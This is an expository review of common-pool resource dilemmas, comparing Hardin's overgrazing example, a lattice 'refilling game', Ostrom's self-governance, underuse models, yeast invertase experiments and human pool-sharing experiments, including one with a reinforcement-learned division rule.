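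Overuse among these eight herders has a limit. But if the pasture is open to outsiders, newcomers will add cattle as long as an animal earns anything, until there are 72 cattle and nobody makes a profit. Hardin's conclusion therefore depends on open access as well as on private gains and shared costs. He also assumed that herders decide independently, so none can offer to keep fewer cattle if the others do the same. Even when profit falls to zero, some grass can remain, because a pasture with logistic growth disappears only if the cattle keep eating a larger share of it than it can regrow.

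Herders who copied one another, as players do on the lattice, would do more damage than herders who calculated their own profits. Suppose eight herders keep eight cattle each and one adds a ninth. That herder's profit drops from 16 to 15.75, but each of the others' drops to 14. The largest herd is now the most profitable, so the others copy it, even though adding the animal lowered its owner's profit. Once all eight herders keep nine cattle, profits are zero, even if no new herders join.

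### Taking too much and putting back too little

Economists call overgrazing an appropriation problem, because it concerns how much people withdraw from a resource. A provision problem concerns who contributes to creating or maintaining a resource. Many resources have both problems. Farmers on an irrigation canal, for example, may take too much water and may also leave their neighbours to clear the silt.

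The refilling game is a provision problem because all members of a group draw equal endowments, and a defector gains only by keeping the c units that a cooperator would contribute. Its closest parallel in Hardin's essay is pollution, which he described as the tragedy in reverse. A factory owner who discharges untreated waste saves the cost of cleaning it and bears only part of the damage. Like a defector, the owner withholds a contribution that would benefit everyone.

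In the pasture, the gain from an extra animal shrinks as the herds grow and disappears at eight cattle each, so overuse can limit itself to some extent. Underpayment in the refilling game doesn't limit itself, because a defector saves the same c whether the pool is full or empty.

The incentives also differ. Hardin's herders gain from adding cattle whether or not they compare incomes. In the refilling game, withholding a contribution leaves a player better off in the long run only when α is below 5 or the pool will be full or nearly full without it. Otherwise, defectors spread only because players copy whoever earns more.

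Hardin proposed to prevent overuse through private property or through public ownership with rationed entry, for instance by auction or lottery. For pollution, he proposed laws and taxes. Private ownership would also work in the refilling game, because a sole user would keep the whole return on a contribution and so would gain by contributing whenever α exceeded 1, as long as the pool remained scarce.

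Dividing a real resource can have drawbacks that the lattice model omits. Balestra and colleagues note that Hardin never said how many property rights to create. In their model, dividing a resource into more plots lowers total monitoring costs but slows regrowth, because the plots contribute less to one another's recovery. For some resources, a single undivided plot supports the largest stock.

Limiting each herder to four or five cattle would bring profits in the pasture close to their maximum, but a quota would not solve the problem in the refilling game. Everyone in that game already obeys the endowment ceiling, b, and Chen and Perc found that raising it lets cooperators survive over a wider range of α. A stricter quota would reduce withdrawals, which are already equal, but would not make defectors contribute. Closing the resource to outsiders would not help either, because each pool already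 has a fixed membership that includes the defectors.

### Two routes to an empty pool

In the refilling game, pools can run out when α is too low. They can also run out when α or the initial stock is very large, because early abundance lets defectors take over before the reserves run down.

Hardin's account resembles the first route because overuse brings hardship from early on. In the numerical example, profit per herder falls from 40 to 36, 28 and finally 16 as the herds grow. In the second route, however, the last cooperators disappear while endowments are still at their maximum, so someone monitoring only the stock or people's incomes would notice the problem too late.

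Even the first route only partly matches Hardin's tragedy. At α = 1, members of a fully cooperative group earn nothing once the initial stock has gone, the same as a group of defectors, so cooperation could not have made them better off. The parallel is closer at α = 3, where a fully cooperative group would earn 2 units per member from each pool and selfish behaviour can destroy that gain.

A richer pasture does not lead to the second kind of collapse. If each animal earned 36 − T/4, the eight herders would each keep 16 cattle and earn 64, four times as much as before. They would still overgraze, since keeping nine cattle each would earn them 162. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* reaches a similar conclusion about a game in which extraction reduces the next period's stock. If the resource regrows fast enough, it lasts indefinitely and there is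 no dilemma, but if it regrows more slowly, it is depleted.

Early abundance of the resource permanently ends cooperation in the refilling game because players can only copy strategies that still exist around them. Hardin's herders, by contrast, could sell some cattle if smaller herds became profitable, even if they had not seen a neighbour do it. Cooperation can also recover in the oscillating tragedy of Weitz and colleagues, where cooperators never disappear completely.

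Hardin came closest to describing an extinction of restraint in his argument about population. He thought appeals to conscience would defeat themselves, because people who responded by having fewer children would make up a smaller part of each new generation. Selection removes restrained individuals in this argument, as it does in the second route, but there is no resource stock to hide the consequences until those individuals are gone, which is the essential part of that route.

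### Enforcers on a circle

Noailly, Withagen and van den Bergh (2007), in *Spatial Evolution of Social Norms in a Common-Pool Resource Game*, modelled overharvesting directly. Their players sit on a circle and harvest a common resource. Cooperators limit their harvest, defectors take too much, and enforcers limit their harvest and punish defectors. Each player observes only its two nearest neighbours and copies the strategy with the highest average earnings in its neighbourhood.

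The idea of combining restraint with punishment came from an earlier model without neighbourhoods. Sethi and Somanathan's *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* showed that norms of restraint and punishment can withstand invasion by selfish players. The population in their model ends up either with defectors alone or with cooperators and enforcers but no defectors. Noailly and colleagues found many more equilibria when players are arranged on a circle, including some in which all three types coexist. They also found that cooperative equilibria are more likely when the resource stock responds to harvesting than when the model leaves the stock out.

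An example with payoffs chosen for illustration shows how this can happen. When the resource is full, restrained players harvest 10 and defectors harvest 14. Each enforcer fines a neighbouring defector 6, at a cost of 1 to itself. Along the circle, a stretch of cooperators is followed by three enforcers and then by defectors. The second column of payoffs assumes that harvests fall in proportion to the stock while the fine and its cost stay the same.

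| Player | Payoff, full stock | Payoff, stock at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator behind the enforcers | 10 | 4 |
| Enforcer with no defecting neighbour | 10 | 4 |
| Enforcer at the frontier | 9 | 3 |
| Defector at the frontier | 8 | −0.4 |
| Defector further back | 14 | 5.6 |

When the stock is full, the enforcer at the frontier compares average payoffs of 9.5 for enforcing and 8 for defecting, so it keeps enforcing. The defector opposite compares averages of 11 for defecting and 9 for enforcing, so it keeps defecting. The frontier does not move, even though defectors further back earn the most.

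When the stock has fallen to 40%, the same defector sees defectors earning 2.6 on average and an enforcer earning 3, so it becomes an enforcer. In this example, enforcers spread whenever the stock is below half its maximum, because overharvesting then brings in less while the fine stays the same. Chen and Szolnoki's inspectors discourage cheating in the same way. If the stock recovers above half, enforcers stop spreading and some defectors remain.

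The example also needs a band of at least three enforcers. A single enforcer between the cooperators and the defectors would earn 9 while its cooperating neighbour earned 10, so it would stop enforcing. The next defector would then escape the fine and earn 14, and the unprotected cooperator would copy it. Punishment is a contribution that players can leave to their neighbours, so adding enforcers to an appropriation problem creates a provision problem.

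Noailly, van den Bergh and Withagen, in *Local and global interactions in an evolutionary resource game*, placed the same three types on a grid, where the total harvest and the stock affect everyone but enforcers punish only their neighbours. Clusters of cooperators and enforcers can survive among many defectors. Space has a different role in the refilling game, where cooperators would die out if everyone shared a single pool equally. In this model everyone shares the resource, but local punishment can still make defectors earn less than cooperators.

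### Commons that their users govern

Elinor Ostrom argued against Hardin that many communities have managed shared resources successfully without selling them or handing them to a government. Her 1990 book, *Governing the Commons*, examined field studies of such arrangements. In her Nobel lecture, she said that large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world contradict the presumption that governments always protect resources better than users do. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) summarises her conditions for success, which include a way to police the resource's boundaries and rules for governing those inside.

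Hardin's defenders can reply that he wrote about a pasture "open to all", which is not what Ostrom studied. Hardin later remarked that he should have called the essay "The Tragedy of the Unregulated Commons". This reply defends his reasoning about unmanaged access better than it defends his policy conclusions. He presented private property and rationed entry as the choices for saving a resource such as a national park, and left out rules that users make and enforce themselves.

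Falk and colleagues explain how self-government could work even if some users are selfish. They use a model in which some people dislike earning less than others and also dislike earning more, though usually less strongly. With two people, a weight of 0.5 on the dislike of earning more means that someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other.

In the model, fairness can sustain a small reduction in grazing among the eight herders more easily than the best reduction, to five cattle each. If everyone keeps seven, a herder who adds one gains 2 but moves 3.75 ahead of each of the others, so a weight on fairness above 0.53 is enough to prevent it. If everyone keeps five, a herder who adds one gains 6.5 and moves 7.75 ahead, so the weight must be above 0.84.

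It also makes restraint conditional. Herders who would hold back if others did will add cattle if they expect to fall behind, so the group can settle on either high or low use. Talking can help them choose the better outcome, even though it doesn't change anyone's profits. Without sanctions, a few selfish herders can still draw the rest into overuse, but fines imposed by fair-minded herders can keep them in check. In laboratory experiments, groups overuse a resource less when they can communicate or fine one another.

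The refilling game has almost none of these institutions. Its groups have boundaries, since each pool serves five fixed members, but the players cannot talk, agree on a contribution, identify those who did not contribute, punish or exclude them, or change how they divide the pool. The priority rule that Chen and Perc tested comes from outside the group. A collapse on the lattice is therefore not evidence against self-government. Cooperation there shows only that separate pools and imitation can sometimes sustain contributions without self-government.

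### When a commons is used too little

Hardin and Ostrom were both concerned with overuse. *'The tragedy of the commons' by underuse* (Miyanaga and Shimada, 2018) instead examines Japanese semi-natural grasslands that deteriorate or disappear because people no longer use them. *Under-use problem of iriai commons and scale mismatch* (Shimada, 2025) considers the same problem in the forests and grasslands that Japanese villages traditionally held in common.

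Shibasaki, Tateishi and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating the underuse problem in the tragedy of the commons*, developed a model in which either failure can occur. Each of N people uses a logistically growing resource with an intensity u between 0 and 1. A person's payoff has two parts. The first is private, the value of the harvest minus the cost of collecting it:

v(a·u·y)^w − q·u

Here y is the stock, a the highest rate at which one person can harvest, v the value of the harvest and q the cost of use. Each additional unit harvested is worth less than the last if the exponent w is below 1, and more if it is above 1. The second part of the payoff consists of shared benefits, such as clean water or an attractive landscape, which depend only on the stock and may be greatest when it is at an intermediate level.

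Intensity evolves through small changes that spread if they raise a person's payoff. Shared benefits don't influence this process, because at a given stock everyone receives the same amount whatever their own intensity. But these benefits affect which intensity would be best for the whole society, so people may end up using the resource too much or too little.

In one of Shibasaki and colleagues' examples, 100 people share a resource with a carrying capacity of 200 units, and w is 0.6. Their equations give an intensity of about 77% and a stock of about 123 units. If only the harvest matters, the best intensity is about 45%, so people overuse the resource. If shared benefits matter far more than the harvest and are greatest at a stock of 110 units, the best intensity is 90%, so people underuse it.

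When w is above 1, people may stop using the resource. In an example with w = 2, v = 0.5 and q = 0.15, a population that starts below an intensity of about 18% abandons the resource, while one that starts above it moves to maximum use. If the value of the harvest is cut to 0.25, the population abandons the resource wherever it starts. This matches one explanation for underuse in practice, that imported goods have replaced local ones.

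Shibasaki and colleagues also link underuse to depopulation, but their equations give weaker support for this. Fewer users leave a larger stock, which makes harvesting more rewarding for each person who remains. In the example with w = 2, people abandon the resource below an intensity of about 18%, and halving the population lowers that threshold to 16%. Depopulation could still reduce total use because fewer people are harvesting.

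The model also assumes that an abandoned resource grows back to its carrying capacity, so the harm of abandoning it consists of lost shared benefits. Semi-natural grassland can disappear when abandoned, because it needs regular cutting, grazing or burning to stop trees from taking over. People who harvest the grass are also maintaining it. The refilling game separates harvesting from maintenance, since a player can stop contributing to a pool and keep drawing from it.

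## Do microbes and people behave as the models predict?

Yeast cells growing on table sugar can draw on a shared supply without helping to maintain it. Experiments with yeast show that abundance can favour defectors and that a few cooperators can keep a large population fed. Experiments with people show that users who share a pool equally usually empty it. None of these studies started otherwise identical groups with different reserves, so they have not settled whether a large initial stock can eliminate cooperators, as the refilling game predicts.

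### Why making invertase is a form of cooperation

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, makes an enzyme called invertase that splits sucrose (table sugar) into glucose and fructose, two simple sugars the yeast prefers. The reaction takes place close to the cell wall. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on this research, a cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugars it releases, and the rest diffuses away to other cells. Making the enzyme slows a cell's growth, so cells that produce it are cooperators, and cells that use the sugar without producing it are defectors.

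Defectors also exist outside the laboratory, making up about a tenth of yeast strains according to Meadows (2010) in *The Upside of Slackers*. Defectors do not depend entirely on cooperators, because both types can take up some sucrose directly, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) note in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*.

In 2009, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden grew cooperators, which make invertase, together with a strain that could not. The cultures were well mixed, so cooperators had no clusters to protect them, yet in most cases both strains survived because whichever was rare grew faster. *Games microbes play*, a conference abstract on the work, attributes this to the nonlinear benefit of glucose, which helps a starving cell much more than a well-fed one.

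Suppose a cell's growth rate equals the square root of the glucose available to it, minus 0.5 if it makes invertase. A lone cooperator keeps 1 unit of glucose for itself while the defectors around it have almost none, so it grows at a rate of 0.5 and they hardly grow. If cooperators are common and every cell has 100 units from the shared supply, the private unit raises a cooperator's growth rate by only about 0.05. This is less than the 0.5 it loses by making invertase, so defectors grow faster.

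Cooperators in the refilling game have no such private share. If a cooperator kept 1% of what it produced and no one had reached the endowment ceiling, it would earn more than a defector in the same group only when α was above 100. Yeast cooperators can manage with such a small share because they get it when glucose is scarce and therefore valuable. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that cooperation spread in a yeast population as more of the sugar stayed private.

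Gore and his colleagues found that the share of cooperators fell as they raised the amount of glucose in the medium. The extra glucose feeds defectors directly and makes the cooperators' private share less valuable. Ordinary yeast cells also stop making invertase when glucose is plentiful. According to *Games microbes play*, this is the best strategy in the circumstances, because cells then cooperate only when competing against defectors and stop production among other cooperators, where glucose builds up. Limiting essential nutrients, or adding a bacterial competitor that uses them up, makes yeast populations more cooperative.

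As in the refilling game, abundance can help defectors in these results, but the glucose in the medium is supplied from outside rather than built up by earlier contributions. Requejo and Camacho's model is a closer parallel, since only defectors remain in it when the supply is always abundant.

### Fast and efficient sugar users

In *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, MacLean and Gudelj (2006) grew two yeast strains that differed genetically only in how they processed glucose. The cooperators used it efficiently, while the defectors used it quickly and wastefully.

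Cells can obtain energy from glucose quickly by fermentation or more efficiently by respiration. *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior* reports that each molecule of glucose yields 2 molecules of ATP, which powers the cell, through fermentation and 32 through respiration. A fermenting cell must therefore consume glucose 16 times as fast as a respiring cell to obtain energy at the same rate. If it consumes glucose faster than that, it outgrows its respiring neighbours but reduces the number of cells that the sugar can support.

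This is an appropriation problem, like overgrazing, because defectors take too much. MacLean and Gudelj found that the two strains could coexist or one could eliminate the other, depending on how the environment varied in space and time. These results support the general idea that the structure of the environment affects cooperation, but MacLean and Gudelj did not test what happens when cooperators give up some of their own payoff to refill a stock.

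The conflict between speed and efficiency may also depend on how much sugar is present. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* compared glucose consumption with yield, the amount of yeast produced per unit of glucose. In media with 0.25% and 1% glucose, faster consumption went with lower yield (correlation −0.74). The relationship disappeared when the comparison included a medium rich in glucose.

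### A large population with few cooperators

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tracked the size of yeast populations and their share of cooperators. The two strains carried fluorescent proteins of different colours, so a machine could count each. The cultures grew in shaken wells of 0.2 millilitres, with 2% sucrose and only 0.001% glucose. Each day, the researchers diluted the cells 667-fold in fresh medium, so a population had to double more than nine times a day to maintain its size.

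They first followed 60 cultures with different starting densities and shares of cooperators for five days. Populations below a critical size died out, while larger ones moved towards a stable mixture in which only 8.6% of cells were cooperators. This mixture reached about 57,800 cells per microlitre by the end of each day, only about 3% fewer than the 59,600 in a population made up entirely of cooperators.

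The cultures spiralled toward this mixture. In a sparse population, glucose was scarce, and cooperators grew faster than defectors because of their private share of it. As cooperators multiplied, glucose became more plentiful and the population grew, which gave defectors the advantage. The cooperators' fraction of the population then fell until the two strains grew equally fast. A second set of 60 cultures, started close to the stable mixture and followed for eight days, showed the same spiral.

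Populations below the critical size died out even as their share of cooperators rose. Scarcity favoured cooperators over defectors, but too few cooperators remained to release enough glucose for growth.

Sanchez and Gore then diluted established populations more heavily to see how many would survive.

| Change in daily dilution | Cooperators only | Cooperators and defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold for one day, then back to 667-fold | 6 of 6 survived | 0 of 6 survived |
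| Sudden, lasting increase to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 survived | 1 of 6 survived |
| Increase to 1,333-fold, then to 1,739-fold ten days later | 6 of 6 survived | 6 of 6 survived |

The measured densities imply that a 32,000-fold dilution would leave about 1.9 cooperators per microlitre in the first type of population but only 0.16 in the second, although the total number of cells would be almost the same. Mixed populations could withstand shocks only about one-fifth as strong. When conditions worsened in two steps, they had time to adjust.

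Population size was therefore almost no guide to how vulnerable the mixed populations were. Incomes in the refilling game can likewise stay at their maximum while cooperators disappear. The cause is different, because the players live on a reserve, whereas the yeast depended on a few active cooperators.

A mixture of cooperators and defectors can also be the most productive. MacLean and colleagues found that yeast could benefit most as a group when both invertase producers and non-producers were present. The same can happen in the refilling game when contributions exceed what a group can use. With five members, b = 10 and α = 20, three cooperators can keep the pool full. The group receives 50 units and gives up 3, for a net total of 47. Five cooperators would give up 5, leaving 45. But at α = 10, all five must contribute to keep the pool full, so replacing one cooperator with a defector lowers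 the group's total from 45 to 36.

### How yeast differs from players on a lattice

All the yeast cells in a shaken well share one pool, and cooperators survive there because they keep some of what they produce for themselves. Their survival therefore does not confirm that separate local pools sustain cooperation.

Sanchez and Gore's cultures also couldn't build up a reserve. Daily dilution removed nearly all the leftover glucose, and fresh medium supplied the same amount of sucrose each time. The number and type of cells did carry over, so the experiment is closer to the ecological public-goods games of Hauert and colleagues, in which population size changes. Sanchez and Gore note that such games predict the spirals they observed.

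Yeast cells pass their type to their offspring and do not copy better-fed neighbours, so their numbers can change only as fast as cells divide or die. The birth–death version of the refilling game is therefore a better comparison than the imitation version, and cooperators in that version survived a much larger initial stock. Ordinary yeast cells can adjust their invertase production, while a cooperator on the lattice contributes the same amount whatever the stock.

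Spatial structure always helped cooperators in the yeast experiments described in *Games microbes play*. This is consistent with the benefits of clustering in the refilling game, but conflicts with an earlier theory of snowdrift games, in which clustering could be harmful.

Experiments with bacteria also show that a collapse need not end cooperation. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2017) describes engineered bacteria whose shared product lets them survive a lethal stress. Defectors can make the population collapse, but the collapse can then help cooperation persist. This effect requires spatial constraints and a product that the bacteria cannot live without. In the refilling game, by contrast, cooperators may be gone before the collapse.

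### People sharing one pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested how people treat a pool that they both draw down and refill. In their first experiment, 160 groups of four played online for 40 rounds, without knowing in advance how many there would be. Each pool started full, at 200 units. In every round, an allocation rule gave each player an endowment, and the player decided how much to return and how much to keep.

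The published growth factor is 0.4, so each returned unit adds 1.4 units to the pool. The earlier preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), gives the factor as 1.4 in the same formula, which would add 2.4 units, but its description of the game gives the correct multiplier of 1.4.

Three of the four allocation rules distributed the entire pool each round, either equally, in proportion to the players' previous returns, or half by each method. The next round's stock was then 1.4 times the total returned, up to 200 units. A scarce pool in the refilling game works the same way with α = 1.4, apart from the upper limit.

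To keep the pool at 200, the players had to return about 143 units between them, or 71% of what they received. That left each player about 14 units. If one player returned nothing, the other three had to return 95% of what they received to make up the difference. If everyone returned half, the pool would fall below 6 units in ten rounds.

The table shows how much a player's next endowment rises for each unit returned, calculated from the published formula for a pool below its upper limit. It also gives the results for the 40 groups that played under each rule.

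| Division rule | Increase in next endowment per unit returned | Games lasting 40 rounds | Games ending with all four players active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.35 | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 0.875 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 1.4 | 60% | 0% |

Under equal division, only two of the 40 groups sustained their pools. Each player received just over a third of a unit for each unit returned, so it was tempting to rely on the others. Players could see how much each person had returned, but they could not fine or exclude anyone.

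Proportional division removes this temptation because each player's next endowment is 1.4 times what that player returned. Until the pool reaches its limit, it works like four separate savings accounts. Players still had to return enough to maintain their endowments. Someone who returned half of every endowment would see it shrink by 30% a round, from 50 units to less than 1 after about eleven rounds. Players could return only whole units, so someone with less than 1 unit had to keep it and then received nothing more. A player who returned nothing even once also received nothing more.

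Players therefore dropped out one by one, and no game under this rule ended with all four active. Oin and colleagues' simulated players fell into a similar poverty trap. Proportional division produced higher total earnings than equal division but distributed them much less evenly, with a Gini coefficient of just under 0.4.

The experiment provides good evidence that equal division encourages free riding among people. It also fits the refilling game's prediction that cooperators cannot last when everyone shares one pool equally. But at a multiplication factor of 1.4, the ordinary public-goods game predicts the same failure, so the result cannot show whether people respond to stocks as Chen and Perc propose.

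The experiment had no neighbourhoods or overlapping groups, and every pool started with the same amount. A test of the prediction about initial stocks would need to vary that amount, cap what each player could draw, and place players in several overlapping groups, as on the lattice. If four players each drew the maximum of 10 units a round, a pool of 40 would last one round without returns and a pool of 400 would last ten.

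### Division rules that respond to the stock

The other 40 groups played under a rule that Koster and colleagues developed by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error. They first trained simulated players to imitate people's choices, then trained the rule to maximise those players' total earnings. With human players, the learned rule produced about 150% more than proportional division and a lower Gini coefficient, just over 0.2. Under this rule, 65% of games lasted all 40 rounds, and in more than half of those, all four players were still active.

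The learned rule gave free riders nothing for about one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous endowment. It also divided the pool more equally when the stock was high. Koster and colleagues approximated it with a simpler rule. If R is the current stock, a share (R/200)²² of the pool is divided equally and the rest in proportion to the previous round's returns. A full pool of 200 units is divided equally, but the equal share falls to 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180.

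This rule resembles Chen and Perc's priority rule for cooperators. Both reward contributors in a shortage and divide the pool equally when it is full. Pools in their simulations could stay full at high α despite many defectors, but the pool in the human game drops below its limit as soon as players return less than 71% of it, so free riders could not benefit from equal division for long.

In the second experiment, the simpler rule earned players as much as the learned rule and distributed the earnings more equally. A retrained version of the learned rule later earned players more than the simpler rule, but they still preferred the simpler one and considered it fairer and easier to understand. All participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States.

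### Does scarcity make people cooperate?

The pool ran out in 38 of the 40 groups that Koster and colleagues studied under equal division, and the growing shortage did not restore contributions in time. This casts doubt on an assumption that researchers sometimes make when they model feedback between behaviour and resources. *Steering eco-evolutionary game dynamics with manifold control*, for example, starts from the premise that a depleted resource favours cooperation in human society. However, players in the experiment could not return more than they received, so scarcity also limited their ability to help.

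In *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game*, Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues (2021) studied a resource that regrew logistically. Twenty players shared each stock, which started at half its maximum, and could see its current level. Each player repeatedly chose between a smaller harvest and one 57% larger. The stock would settle at 30% of its maximum if everyone chose the smaller harvest, and would run out if everyone chose the larger one.

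In the first set of games, players received money according to their own harvests. In the second, two groups competed, and only the group with the larger total harvest received money, which it divided according to individual harvests. The table gives the approximate shares of cooperators Tu and colleagues report. The last column shows the long-run stock their equation predicts if those shares stay constant.

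| Participants | Basis of payment | Cooperators | Predicted stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yunnan University, China | Individual harvest | 20% | 0% |
| University of California, Berkeley | Individual harvest | 40% | 6% |
| University of California, Berkeley | Competition between groups | 60% | 14% |
| Yunnan University, China | Competition between groups | 80% | 22% |

Tu and colleagues say that the individual-payment games ended in depletion and the competitive games sustained the resource. The contrast appears to have been sharper in China, since 40% cooperation would be enough to sustain a small stock, according to the equation.

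The payment method weakens the comparison. According to the instructions, players in an individual-payment game divided a fixed sum, in one example $200 among 20 players. If everyone harvested equally, each player received $10 whether or not the stock lasted. Saving the stock therefore could not increase the group's total payment, and players could earn more only by harvesting more than the others. In the competitive games, a lasting stock could help a group win. The individual-payment games also always came first, so experience may have contributed to the later improvement.

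Still, depletion did not produce high cooperation without a suitable incentive. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources*, a summary of the research, reports that people adjusted their harvests as the resource declined, but cooperated only when rewards depended on shared goals. It also reports that cooperation may emerge when users receive information about the stock, but the 2021 experiments do not isolate that effect because players saw the stock level under both payment methods.

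The experiments connected players through three kinds of network, including one that linked every player to every other, and the type of network made little difference. This result is consistent with neighbourhoods mattering in the refilling game. Each group in the experiments shared a single stock, so the network determined whose choices and earnings a player could see but did not affect who benefited from restraint.

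Slow regrowth is another form of scarcity. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tested its effect in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, and their results do not support the view that scarcity promotes cooperation. Before the game, they measured each participant's willingness to follow a rule at a personal cost. Groups preserved the resource only when regrowth was favourable and enough members were willing to follow rules.

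Abundance therefore had a different effect in this experiment than in the yeast cultures. Added glucose allowed yeast to grow without cooperators, whereas faster regrowth made people's restraint more likely to preserve the stock. A large initial stock, unlike a high regrowth rate, only postpones a shortage.

Field experiments have used simpler regrowing resources that participants can easily understand. In a fishery game by Cardenas and colleagues, which Pająk (2016) describes in *Natural dynamics of common-pool resources in experimental research*, fish are either abundant or scarce. Low effort (1 unit) earns a player 7 when fish are abundant and 2 when they are scarce. High effort (2 units) earns 8 when they are abundant and 3 when they are scarce, and not fishing earns nothing. If the group's total effort reaches 5 units or more, abundant fish become scarce, and they recover only if the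 total stays at 1 or below for two consecutive rounds.

High effort adds 1 to a player's immediate earnings whether fish are abundant or scarce, so scarcity does not reduce the temptation to overfish. Letting the fish recover can still be worthwhile, but only if the other players also hold back. A player who stops fishing for two rounds gives up at most 6, then earns 7 a round with low effort instead of the 3 a round that high effort earns when fish are scarce. Two rounds of abundance are enough to make up the loss.

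Cardenas and colleagues also designed a forest game that starts with 100 trees in ten rows. After each round of cutting, one new tree grows for every complete row. The group can cut nine trees a round indefinitely, but the forest stops regrowing if fewer than ten trees remain. If players consider only their immediate gain, they reach this point by the sixth round.

Researchers have used these games in Thailand and South America to study rules and monitoring. Prediger and colleagues adapted the fishery game to compare grazing decisions by farmers in Namibia and South Africa. Comparing behaviour in rich and poor states of such a game does not isolate the effect of scarcity, because groups usually reach the poor state by harvesting heavily. Lower cooperation there may reflect who is in the group as well as how people respond to a shortage. Randomly assigning groups to different starting stocks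 would separate the two.
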